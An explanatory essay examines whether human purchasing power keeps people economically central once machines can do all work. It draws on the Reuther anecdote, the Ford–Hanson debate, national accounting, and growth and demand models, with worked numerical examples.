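# Does consumer demand preserve human economic standing once labor is unnecessary?

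## The claim that an economy needs human buyers

Full automation is a hypothetical state of the economy in which machines can do every task needed for production at least as cheaply as people can. Most households today live mainly on wages, so the idea raises a worry about how people would get by. A common reply is to ask who will buy the products if nobody earns a wage. *If AI steals jobs*, an opinion piece in the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail, contains the question in almost those words. People who ask it usually infer that because firms need customers, somebody will have to make sure ordinary people have money, and so people will stay economically central as consumers after employers have stopped needing them as workers.

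The claim can be assessed without predicting whether full automation will ever arrive, so full automation is treated here as a premise. In economics, consumer demand means wanting a good and being able to pay for it, so a hungry person with no money wants bread but adds nothing to the demand for it.

### How people make the case

The argument most often appeals to the self-interest of business. *The Coming Robot Reckoning* (2016), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, calls it unlikely that owners and a few highly skilled workers will reap the benefits of automation while a huge underclass lives in misery, which is the standard prediction. It cites Henry Ford's insight that a decent wage gave the company customers for its cars as well as satisfied workers. By the same reasoning, the owners of the machines also suffer if most people cannot afford what the machines make.

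Paying workers more so that they can buy the firm's products is weak advice for a single firm. Suppose Ford pays a worker an extra dollar, the worker spends all of it on Ford cars, and a dollar's worth of car costs eighty cents to make. Ford has paid a dollar to earn twenty cents. It does much better if other firms pay the high wages and their workers buy its cars. But every firm is in the same position, so they may all cut wages and end up worse off.

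No single firm will sustain consumer demand, but a state can tax all firms and give the money to consumers, for instance through a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. On this view, governments will have little choice, because the economy would otherwise break down.

Other people argue that an economy needs human buyers because, as Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production. A factory that serves nobody does seem pointless, and this is a reasonable view of what an economy ought to do. But it doesn't show what an economy will do, because a factory's owners decide what it makes, and their purposes need not include many other people.

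### From Reuther's retort to Reich's column

The claim owes much of its fame to a story about Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers. In the usual telling, Henry Ford II shows Reuther around a newly automated car plant and asks how Reuther will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks in return how Ford will get them to buy cars.

Garson O'Toole, who investigates the origins of quotations, reports in *Quote in the News* (2014) that Reuther did say such an exchange took place in the early 1950s, but described the other speaker only as "a company official" or "one of the management people". The earliest trace O'Toole found is from a union conference on automation in November 1954, for which the union prepared the report it published as UAW-CIO's *Automation* (1955). By 1956 Time was already calling the story a legend. In its version, an unnamed Ford executive walks Reuther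 through the company's automated engine plant in Cleveland. The retellings set in the 1960s therefore cannot be right, and Henry Ford II was probably added later. The retort is Reuther's, but we have only his word that a manager prompted it. O'Toole also points out that the retort was aimed at the elder Henry Ford, who had promised a car "so low in price that no man making a good salary" would have to go without.

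Reuther meant the point seriously, and warned Congress that a country drifting into automation risked mass unemployment and "catastrophic depression". Time's *Automation* also reports the reply that Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, gave the next day. Fairless called the fears "just plain silly" and pointed to the telephone industry, where the number of American operators had grown by 159,000, or 79 percent, between 1940 and 1950, even as dial phones spread. His answer was reasonable in a decade when machines left people plenty to do, but it doesn't apply to full automation, which by definition leaves no work that needs people.

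Reuther's union included higher take-home pay in its bargaining goals for 1958, arguing that mass production needed a mass market. By February 1967 Reuther was asking Congress for a different remedy. According to an extract published by CESJ, a group that campaigns for wider share ownership, he wanted companies to distribute stock to their workers, and called the existing ownership of corporate wealth "appallingly undemocratic and unhealthy". A worker who holds stock has an income that does not depend on any firm needing that worker as a customer.

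Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur not related to the carmakers, built the retort into a theory. His 2015 book, *Rise of the Robots*, retells the Reuther story and ends by calling for a guaranteed income. Ford had explained the reasoning in more detail earlier, and the economist Robin Hanson quotes that explanation at length and rejects it in *Take both econ tech seriously*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. In outline, Ford argues that modern products exist because of the mass market, since high volume lowers costs and makes quality easier to control. Demand for such products depends more on the number of customers than on how rich each one is, because nobody buys forty cell phones. In this account, as machines replace workers, income moves to a small group of owners, whose purchases cannot make up for the lost customers' purchases. Sales fall, firms automate further to save money, and sales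 fall again.

Hanson replies that producers can make what the rich want, and that growth and innovation are as feasible for elite products as for mass ones. Hanson seems right on this point. People want only so many phones, but it is much less clear that they run out of things to spend money on, since someone who has no use for a second phone may still want an estate, a private laboratory or a larger stake in next year's data centers.

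The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has a similar fear for a different reason. In *Who Owns the Future?*, he argues that treating information as free works only while most of the economy is about something else. Knowledge at Wharton describes his larger worry that a few companies and individuals will grow very rich while the economy as a whole shrinks, along with jobs and the middle classes. Lanier told an audience in 2015 that "we've created only half of the economy" (Shorenstein Center, *Jaron Lanier*, 2015), meaning that online services give their users convenience but have not created wealth for most of them. His remedy is to pay people for their data. A review in Reason objects that jobs which create no wealth are a cost, not a benefit. That is true, but it applies more to make-work than to Lanier's payments. People would receive those payments for supplying useful data, not because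 anyone needed them as buyers, and the payments would last only as long as somebody needed the data.

In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, former US labor secretary Robert Reich (2026) asks where the AI industry's revenue will come from once AI has shrunk the middle class. His July column, which Senator Bernie Sanders's office reposted, cites some $3.2 trillion of AI deals in half a year. Reich proposes wealth taxes to fund care services, a public fund that would own half of all AI shares and pay every citizen a dividend, or a basic income funded by corporate profits. He concedes that political will is the hard part, but suggests that some of it may come from AI leaders "realizing how much they will need a consuming public".

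Some governments are already discussing such payments, though not always for that reason. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, now thinks basic income deserves serious consideration, and that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested it could cushion the disruption from AI. Mureithi, writing for a network that promotes basic income, would rather justify it as a way of sharing the gains. Neither justification depends on firms being short of customers.

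### Where purchasing power comes from

Economists describe the movement of money through an economy as a circular flow. Households supply firms with labor and the use of their property. Firms pay for both and make goods, and households spend that income on the goods, which returns the money to firms to pay out again. People who ask "who will buy" are imagining this flow without wages.

Wages are only one source of purchasing power, however. People can also receive capital income, which comes from owning productive assets and includes profits, dividends, interest and rent. A third source is transfers, which are money received without supplying work or assets in return, such as a pension benefit or a basic income. People can also borrow or spend their savings, but a lender will expect repayment from one of these three sources.

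The labor share is the fraction of national income paid for work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, land and other assets. In an economy with an income of $1,000 and a labor share of 60 percent, workers receive $600 and owners $400. If machines take over all the work and double the output, the labor share falls to zero and owners receive $2,000. Total purchasing power has doubled, and the owners hold all of it. The core of Hanson's reply to Ford is that if capital and labor are the only owned inputs, a smaller fraction for labor means a larger one for capital.

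Ford answered that shares are worth what investors expect companies to earn, so if consumers stop buying, the shares sink and the owners are poor too. Hanson thinks this confuses a stock (the price of a share) with a flow (what a machine earns for its owner this year). The owner gets those earnings whatever the share price does. Ford then described a sudden change in which machines go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent within four years, mortgage defaults reach record levels, and consumption and investment both collapse. Hanson granted that such a shock would be disruptive but denied that production had to fall.

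The two are partly addressing different questions. Hanson's arithmetic shows who receives the income once firms have made and sold the goods, but not that the recipients will spend it. Reich's column has a related difficulty, because he expects both that profits will flow to "an ever-smaller circle of owners" and that AI companies will run short of buyers. Owners who receive those profits would have plenty of money to spend, and without buyers there would be no profits to receive. Both can happen together only for a while, and only if the owners neither consume nor invest what they earn.

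### What the spending identity leaves open

Ford's last word in the exchange with Hanson was an appeal to national accounting: production equals consumption plus investment, and both would be in free fall. The full identity is

Y = C + I + G + NX

Here Y is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. C is consumption. I is investment, the purchase of machines, buildings and software for use in later production. G is government spending on goods and services, such as roads or weapons, and NX is exports minus imports. G excludes transfers such as a basic income, which enter the sum only when the recipients spend the money, and then count as C.

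An identity is true by definition. Statisticians count unsold goods as investment, as additions to inventory, so the two sides match in a slump as well as in a boom. Nobody can therefore use the identity to prove that spending will hold up or that it will collapse.

It also doesn't determine who must consume. Suppose output is $1,000 and trade is in balance. In one economy, wage earners consume $550, owners consume $100, firms invest $200 and the government buys $150 worth of goods. In another, owners consume $250, firms invest $600, the government buys $150 worth of goods and everybody else buys nothing. Spending adds up to $1,000 in both, even though the second economy would be grim for most of the people in it.

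Ford partly concedes the point when he explains that the slave economy of the American South lasted so long without a mass of paid consumers because it was mainly an export economy. Its producers didn't need their workers to buy the crop, as long as some buyer had something to offer. The comparison is limited because the world as a whole has nowhere to export to, but consumption and investment can be large for the same reason that the South's net exports were.

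Ford's argument depends on firms investing only when they expect to sell to consumers, so that a fall in consumption (C) also lowers investment (I). That may well happen, but determining when requires a model of how firms behave, which the accounting identity cannot provide.

### Lions, and a hundred dollars

In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, a short post from late November on the forum LessWrong, cousin_it (2026) calls the claim a fallacy because demand in itself has no value. Anyone with a heap of food can feed it to lions, and the lions will provide demand until the food runs out. But people trade to get something back, and lions give hardly anything in exchange, so there is no point in supplying them.

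The post then argues that the cycle of production and spending does not need human buyers. An AI company can consume electricity much as a person consumes food, sell its work to other AI companies, and spend the proceeds on growth. Whether machines and the firms that run them could sustain an economy among themselves is a large, separate question. To illustrate what would happen to people, cousin_it uses the native creatures of the video game *Factorio*, which live among ever larger automated factories. If a creature offered a factory owner a bundle of twigs to leave the local water alone, the owner would refuse, because the water is used to make goods that other companies will pay more for. cousin_it thinks a world like this is the most likely future and offers little support for that beyond competitive pressure, but the point about the lions does not depend on this forecast.

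A defender of consumer demand could reply that customers, unlike lions, pay. So it matters where their money came from. Suppose a government taxes the owners of an automated economy $100 and gives the money to people who own nothing. They spend it all on goods from the owners' firms, which use $60 worth of energy and machine time to make them.

| | Owners' money | Non-owners' money | Owners' energy and machine time |
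|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $0 | $60 |
| After the tax and the transfer | $0 | $100 | $60 |
| After the purchase | $100 | $0 | $0 |

The owners have their $100 back but $60 less in resources, and the non-owners have the goods. A company accountant would correctly record a $40 profit on the sale, but the owners paid the $100 in tax that funded it. In general, if each dollar of sales uses up c dollars of resources, a transfer of T dollars leaves owners worse off by c times T. A higher profit margin reduces the loss but cannot turn it into a gain as long as production uses resources the owners could have used for something else.

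Some owners can still gain. If one owner makes all the sales but pays only $10 of the tax, and a second owner pays the other $90, the first gains $30 and the second loses $90. A company that sells to ordinary households may therefore sincerely lobby for a basic income, provided that others pay for most of it. Owners as a group still lose $60, and some of them will lobby against it.

The same accounting applies to what remains of Ford's point about the mass market. If a phone costs $1 billion to design, the design cost per buyer is $1 with a billion buyers and $1,000 with a million. Rich buyers benefit from the presence of poorer ones because the poorer ones spend their own money. If the rich have to fund the other 999 million purchases, they pay the full $1 billion design cost plus the cost of making the extra phones.

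The example assumes that the energy and machine time had another use. If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, running them for the non-owners takes nothing away from anybody. Suppose that $45 of the $60 was machine time that no one else wanted, and $15 was fuel that the owners could have saved. The transfer then costs the owners $15, and the economy produces $100 worth of goods that would not otherwise exist. If the sellers spend some of their takings at other idle firms, output rises further, and owners as a group may even gain. This happens in ordinary recessions, which is probably the main reason the consumer-demand argument sounds like common sense. Estimating how long such idleness could last under full automation requires models of demand, but owners with idle machines could also use them to make something they want themselves, or build fewer machines of that kind next time.

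Owners might also accept the loss for reasons unrelated to sales. They may feel morally obliged to, they may fear unrest, or voters may force them to. Hanson allows that high inequality could be wrong and could threaten political stability. These are serious reasons, but each could persist or fail whether or not anyone needs customers.

### What it would mean to keep one's standing

Economic standing here means a person's secure income, bargaining power, and influence over what the economy produces. Today, paid work often provides all three. A nurse earns a steady income, can quit or strike, and, through spending, helps decide which shops and films survive.

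Someone living on a transfer has an income, and a say in what firms make, as long as the money keeps arriving, but the security of that income depends on whoever pays it. In a video that The American Bazaar reported on, Sanders responded to Elon Musk's prediction that work will become optional by asking, "And who's going to determine the check that you get, really?" By the arithmetic above, the owners have no commercial reason to make that check large unless their machines would otherwise be idle.

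Bargaining power is the weakest of the three for such a person. When workers strike, the employer loses output. If the non-owners in the example refuse to buy, the owners keep the $60 worth of energy and machine time and can use it for something else.

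## Growth models: what people earn when machines can do their work

People could still earn wages even when machines can do every job. If there are too few machines to do all the work, employers will keep hiring people, provided a person costs no more than a machine that does the same job. The wage could be high or very low. Economists study how high it would be with growth models, which are sets of equations that link what an economy produces to what its workers and owners earn.

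### From inputs to pay

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can produce from given inputs, usually labor, L, and capital, K. Capital here means machines, buildings and software, not money. If firms compete for workers, the same formula also determines pay. A firm gains by hiring one more person whenever that person adds more to output than the wage, so firms bid wages up until they equal this added output, called the marginal product of labor. The rent on a machine likewise settles at the machine's marginal product. Real employers often have some power to pay less. Philip Trammell points out in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that this doesn't change the direction of the results as long as wages stay within some fixed fraction of the marginal product.

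Output in these models consists of goods, so the wage is a real wage: it measures what an hour's pay can buy.

One common production function is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital. The number r sets the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r) and measures how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 2, if wages rise 1 percent relative to machine rents, firms use 2 percent more machines per worker. Doubling both inputs doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale.

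The marginal product of labor works out as (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1−r). Multiplying by L and dividing by Y gives the labor share:

labor share = (1 − a)L^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

If a = 0.4 and K = L = 1, output is 1, and workers receive 0.6 and owners 0.4, whatever the elasticity. Suppose K then rises to 100 while the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output | Labor share | Wage | Wage relative to start | Owners' income | Output if nobody worked |
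|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 99% | 1.64 | 2.7 times | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.31 | 60% | 3.79 | 6.3 times | 2.52 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.16 | 13% | 2.76 | 4.6 times | 18.40 | 16 |
| Perfect substitutes | 40.60 | 1.5% | 0.60 | unchanged | 40.00 | 40 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, machines are nearly useless without people to run them. The labor that used to run one machine is now spread across a hundred, and rents fall so far that all hundred together earn less than the one did. At an elasticity of 2, the extra machines do much of the work themselves but still make each worker more productive. The labor share falls from 60 to 13 percent, yet the wage rises 4.6-fold because output grows about 21-fold, far more than labor's share of it shrinks.

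Only the bottom two rows are compatible with full automation. With an elasticity of 1 or less, output would be zero if nobody worked, so there must be some work that machines cannot do. Most estimates from actual economies are in that range, and *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a post on the economist Brian Albrecht's site, puts most of them well below 1. But those economies depend on human labor, so the estimates are a poor guide to an economy that doesn't.

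The last column is relevant to bargaining power because it shows that people can earn more even as production depends on them less. At an elasticity of 2, a general strike would reduce output by 84 percent with one machine and by 24 percent with a hundred, though workers earn 4.6 times as much in the second case.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a more general result. In a competitive economy with constant returns, the labor share at which wages peak depends only on capital per worker, and wages are lower when the labor share is above that level. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialized countries are all above it, and that the falling labor share contributed about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The theorem is straightforward algebra, but the estimates are less certain because they hold a productivity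 term constant while the labor share varies. The effect of that assumption depends on the units of measurement, so counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars could reverse the sign of the estimated wage effect.

### When the wage falls too

With perfect substitutes the wage in the table stagnates, but it doesn't fall. For it to fall, something else has to run short. Suppose that machines and people are interchangeable and that both need land, T, which nobody can make more of:

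Y = T^0.3 (K + L)^0.7

An economy with one unit of land, one unit of labor and no machines has an output of 1, of which workers earn 0.7 and landowners 0.3. Adding 99 machines raises K + L from 1 to 100 and output to 25.1, but the wage drops to 0.18, about a quarter of what it was, because each worker or machine has a hundredth of the land to work with. The machines' owners earn 17.4 in total and the landowners 7.5. Labor's share of output also falls, from 70% to 0.7%, although there is 25 times as much to buy.

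This can happen even when machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. If the elasticity formula replaces K + L in the example, adding machines lowers the wage whenever the elasticity exceeds 1/0.3, or about 3.3. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has a similar pair of thresholds for AI and labor. Before the rest of the economy adjusts, more AI lowers the labor share once the elasticity passes 1, but lowers the wage only once it passes about 3. Between those thresholds, workers get a smaller share of income but a higher wage.

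The effect of the fixed input depends on its exponent. If land's exponent were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the same hundredfold increase would cut the wage by only a fifth. Trammell notes that natural resources account for a fairly small share of income today and considers this force weak, at least while the economy remains similar to today's. Better technology can also make up for scarce land. In the original example, an invention that quadrupled everyone's productivity would restore the wage.

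Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, doubts that invention can keep this up forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down, possibly below subsistence, the income needed to stay alive and able to work. In a purely human economy such low wages would not last, because people would die, labor would become scarcer and pay would recover. Machines would prevent that recovery if they could do the same work using less energy than a person needs. The model gives no dates, but Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and two in three within a century. Barnett also stresses that people could still live well on dividends,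 welfare or charity.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Korinek and Juelfs (2023), in *Preparing for the Non-Existent Future of Work*, list several objections to the idea that labor will become redundant. One is that the economy needs human demand. Another is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in a day a machine can bake 10 loaves or assemble 20 circuit boards, while a person can bake 2 loaves or assemble 1 board. In the time it takes to bake one loaf, the machine could assemble two boards, but the person could assemble only half a board. So the person should bake and the machine should assemble. If the person trades one loaf to the machine's owner for one board, the person ends the day with a loaf and a board, instead of the loaf and half a board they could have made alone. The owner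 also gains, because they get a loaf for one board instead of giving up two to bake it.

The price of a loaf cannot go above two boards, though, because at that price using the machine to bake bread is just as good as trading for it. Even at the best possible price, a day of the person's work is worth two loaves. If it takes three loaves a day to stay alive, the person starves despite gaining from trade. The same person may once have baked four loaves a day with wheat from a field that now holds a data center.

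Asked about comparative advantage in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (Pethokoukis 2022), Korinek replied that it predicts that exchange will benefit both sides, but not that the terms will be good enough for people to make a living. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a LessWrong post, adds that around 20 percent of people in Africa are undernourished today. These people can trade, and comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone.

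### A race between automation and investment

The examples so far assume that more machines appear. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) let households choose how much to invest, while technology advances at a pace those choices don't affect. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task humans can.

In their model, production requires many small tasks, and plenty of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. On the tasks machines can do, a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labor. A unit of labor earns more than a unit of capital as long as the ratio of capital to labor is greater than the ratio of tasks machines can do to tasks they can't. If there is as much capital as labor, this premium disappears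 once machines can do half of the tasks. If there is ten times as much capital, it lasts until they can do about 91 percent. Beyond that point, there are more people than it takes to do the human-only tasks, so some work alongside machines and earn what a machine would.

For a given amount of capital, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. Putting idle capital to use on more tasks initially makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but wages fall once people have to crowd into too few of them. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labor and tasks that depend heavily on one another, wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent. A long period of rising wages does not rule out a sudden collapse.

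Investment works in the other direction, because more capital makes labor scarce again. Suppose the fraction of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a fixed percentage each year but never reaches zero. With the parameter values that Korinek and Suh use, faster automation raises wage growth until that percentage reaches 9. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but more slowly than output. Above 18 percent they collapse to what a machine earns. (In the middle range the labor share must shrink toward zero. The paper has it rising to one, but this contradicts its own growth rates.)

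If machines can eventually do every task, no amount of saving keeps wages from collapsing. In a simulation where this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. Where it takes five years, they collapse after about three, and the economy then grows by 18 percent a year. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks for people, and wages begin to recover around year nine. Adding a fixed input that receives 10 percent of income hurts workers, since wages then peak after about a decade even when automation is slow and never complete. Automating research could help them by making everything, including people, more productive.

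With the paper's starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, but relying on that figure would be unwise. Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh fit a formula to today's economy and then make capital a perfect substitute for labor while holding one parameter fixed. Trammell argues that they could equally have held a different parameter fixed and reached almost any wage. In Trammell's example, owners can turn capital into either robots or the equipment that robots and people both use. If a robot takes a lot of capital to build, most of the extra capital becomes equipment and wages rise. If it takes little, robots crowd the available equipment and wages fall.

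### Why wages might rise anyway

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, are more optimistic. They assume constant returns to scale, perfect competition and a constant interest rate, and compare economies that have fully adjusted to different levels of technology. In the simplest version, with one kind of good and one kind of worker,

total wages = output − (interest + depreciation) × K

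When a new technology raises the output from given inputs, owners of existing machines still receive only interest and depreciation (the cost of wear on the machines), and any new machines earn exactly what they add. All of the gain therefore goes to workers, whether the technology helps or replaces them.

Caselli and Manning prove that, in an economy with many kinds of goods and workers, new technology raises the average real wage if investment goods, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that investment goods have become relatively cheaper. Caselli and Manning also prove that new technology always raises the wage of at least one kind of worker, and that every kind gains if people can move freely between occupations, so that relative wages stay constant. Without that mobility, most workers could still lose, and some could find no work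 at any wage.

The reason, Manning explains in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, is that labor is the only fixed input and the gains go to the fixed input. Full automation threatens the assumption that labor is fixed, because owners who can build substitutes for people can in effect produce more labor. Caselli and Manning discuss robots identical to people only briefly. In their account, wages and all prices would fall to zero amid "total abundance" once the economy had fully adjusted, but their method cannot describe the transition.

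Caselli and Manning also list other ways for wages to fall. A fixed input besides labor could take the gains, as land does above. Firms could gain the power to charge higher markups. Interest rates could also rise, although they see no clear reason why technology would cause this.

With the numbers in Korinek and Suh's model, a unit of capital earns about 0.16 a year at the start and 0.5 after full automation, and this return does not fall as people accumulate more capital. Owners keep the gains that go to workers under Caselli and Manning's assumptions. Trammell describes how this can hurt workers even when land is plentiful. If machines that work alone earn increasingly more, owners will stop buying tools for people unless those tools earn as much, and people with fewer tools produce less.

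The optimistic results are correct, but they rest on an assumption that full automation could well make false. For instance, we can't safely infer from two centuries of rising wages that the return on capital will stay the same once capital no longer needs workers.

### Pay limited by the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do any kind of work given enough computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing (such as producing energy or moving goods), from supplementary work, which need not (such as crafts or hospitality). In the model, a competitive economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, because the compute is worth more elsewhere.

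A worker's pay then depends on how much compute the worker saves. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of compute to do a nurse's job, and each unit could earn 20 cents a day in another use. The nurse can earn at most $200 a day, because at any higher wage the hospital would use compute instead. If the supply of compute grows a thousandfold, total output grows with it, but the nurse still earns at most $200.

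The labor share therefore falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^54 for all the compute the economy could have in the long run. Ten billion brains come to at most 10^28, a negligible fraction of that total. The figures are very rough, but the conclusion would hold even if they were off by many orders of magnitude.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so if they earn more by joining the AI economy, they cannot be worse off as a group. Individuals can still end up worse off, especially if a new algorithm suddenly takes over the last task in which their skill was scarce.

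Restrepo acknowledges that the proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. In the land example, people in such a zone could still produce 1 unit of output, but the land they need would now cost 7.5 units to rent. Today's machines and tools pose a similar problem if their owners can earn more by investing in AI. The starting point also matters, because Restrepo's economy before AGI has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation likewise equals the wage with no automation, which is far below what workers earn under partial automation. "No worse than before AGI" may therefore be a weaker guarantee than it sounds for workers whose jobs already depend on machines.

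Restrepo's title refers to people's sense that others depend on their work. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but the same loss would hardly affect an AGI economy.

### Who can still buy

Growth models disagree much more about wages than about the labor share. In a survey of the literature, Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation robustly lowers the labor share, but that wages may rise or fall depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

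The models above show how much income would stop reaching people as wages. They can't show whether firms would run short of customers, because they all assume that people spend or invest everything they earn. Who could still buy things depends on who owns the inputs other than labor, and most of the models include little detail about ownership. Korinek and Suh's model, for example, has a single representative household that owns all the labor and capital. When its wages collapse, it keeps getting richer from its capital.

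Real households would fare very differently depending on what they own. In the land example, workers who own nothing can buy 0.18 units of output, down from 0.7. If workers instead own a tenth of the land, they receive another 0.75 in rent and can buy more than they could before the machines came.

Which asset people own also matters. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns, which would give people a large income in an economy where nearly all income goes to compute. But *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) describes a case in which AI can work without people and there is more compute than problems worth using it on. Compute then earns nothing, and the income goes to whoever controls the problems. A citizen whose only asset was an equal share of the world's data centers would have nothing to spend.

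## Demand models: when lost wages reduce sales

Some economists have dropped the growth models' assumption that people spend or invest everything they earn, to test whether automation could shrink an economy by taking away customers' wages. In several of their models, output falls even though machines can produce more than before. These models are the best formal support for the claim that an economy needs human buyers.

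### An island with ten customers

The economist Alex Imas opens *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with a parable suggested by Tom Cunningham, who collects forecasts of AI-driven growth. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, and everybody lives on fish and coconuts. The workers gather both with the owners' nets and ladders, and spend all their wages on this food. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When someone invents nets that work by themselves, the fishermen switch to picking coconuts. Fish becomes cheaper, and the workers may well end up better off.

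Then someone invents an automatic coconut harvester. The workers now earn nothing and buy nothing, which leaves the ten owners as the only customers. They want 200 items a day between them. The machines could produce 10,000, so most of them stand idle.

Output has collapsed, yet the owners eat exactly as much as before. They could feed the workers at little cost, since the machines have nothing else to do, but they would get nothing out of it. (The parable also assumes that the workers don't go back to fishing by hand for one another. They presumably could, unless the owners controlled the water and the trees as well.)

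Imas then builds a model with less extreme numbers. It depends on the marginal propensity to consume, which is the share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends on consumption. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners 20 cents. With a labor share of 60 percent, the average is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.62. Households also buy a baseline amount, worth 38, whatever their income. Firms make only what households buy, so

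output = baseline consumption / (1 − average propensity to consume)

Before AI, baseline consumption is 38, and people spend 62 cents of each dollar of income on top of that. Each dollar spent becomes somebody's income, part of which is spent again, so output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts the labor share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. Most income now goes to people who spend little of it, and lower prices raise baseline consumption only to 40.

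| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 60% | 5% |
| Spending out of an extra dollar | $0.62 | $0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52.3 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 2.6 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 49.7 |

Output falls by almost half, but owners' income rises by about a quarter because they receive nearly all of the smaller total. The last two rows show each group's income, which is output multiplied by the group's share.

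Imas thinks companies should worry about falling demand too, because even the most efficient business needs customers. In this model, the owners could earn more than 49.7 if the idle machines were running, but they would lose money by funding the extra demand themselves. If the government takes a dollar from the owners and gives it to the workers, workers spend 90 cents more and owners spend 20 cents less. After all the further rounds of spending, output is 92 cents higher. Owners receive 95 percent of that, or 87 cents, so they lose 13 cents. They break even only if workers spend every cent they get. The loss is far smaller than the 60 cents on the dollar in the earlier example, where the owners had other uses for their machines.

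### Running out of things to want

To keep output at 100 after the labor share collapses, baseline consumption would have to double, to 76.5. Imas assumes it hardly rises because of satiation. Once people have enough toasters, food and cars, lower prices don't lead them to buy more. Imas borrows an example from Luis Garicano, artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s without people buying 40,000 times as much. A reader replied under the post that consumption per person did rise about 13,000-fold. If that is right, people took a very long time to have enough light, and they then spent the savings on something else. The whole economy would stall only if owners ran out of things they wanted.

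The model is also very sensitive to small changes in the labor share. With baseline consumption at 40, output falls as soon as the labor share drops below 57 percent, three points under where it started. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2017) calculates that the US labor share fell by five or six points between 1975 and 2014. The American economy grew a great deal in those years. Population and technology grew too, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that the model leaves out something that normally offsets a shift of income toward owners.

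### Where the savings go

The most obvious omission from Imas's basic model is investment, so money that owners don't spend on consumption isn't spent at all. In a real economy, when people want to save more, interest rates tend to fall, which leads firms to borrow and invest more until they have absorbed the extra savings.

Imas therefore adds a second version in which investment starts at 15 percent of output. Once the labor share has collapsed, investment would have to exceed 50 percent of output to keep output at 100. Firms that expect few customers won't invest that much unless borrowing is extremely cheap, and interest rates can't go far below zero, because savers can hold cash instead of lending at a loss. At this floor, savings exceed what firms want to invest, and output falls to about 37, where people are too poor to save more than firms invest. Owners' income now falls too, from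 40 to about 36, although they also have fewer worn-out machines to replace.

Here a transfer comes closer to paying for itself, because firms invest more when their sales rise. If investment stays at 15 percent of output, owners get back about $1.08 for each dollar that the government moves from them to workers. But they also need another 17 cents to replace machines as they wear out, which leaves them 9 cents short. Owners could come out ahead if investment responded more strongly. This is about the strongest commercial case for a basic income that these models offer, and it requires a slump that cheap credit cannot end.

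Much of the public argument concerns the same point. Fortune (2026) reported in February on a memo by Citrini Research, written as if from June 2028, in which AI brings record profits and then mass layoffs shrink the American consumer base. The memo calls the result "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates, because "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods". Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replies much as Hanson did to Martin Ford that the income workers lose goes to owners. In the memo, the labor share falls from 56 to 46 percent. Owners consume some of those ten points and save the rest, and the savings pay for investment such as data centers. Falling prices also slow any downward spiral.

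Savings usually pay for investment, but this could fail if interest rates hit a floor. Albrecht's example of data centers suits the present, when firms are eager to build, but it would be less reassuring if they had already built more than they could use.

Even then, the spending needed to restore demand doesn't have to come from ordinary households. A government could borrow the owners' idle savings to build warships, and output would recover just as it would if the government gave the money to people without wages. The owners could also spend the savings themselves, for example on palaces.

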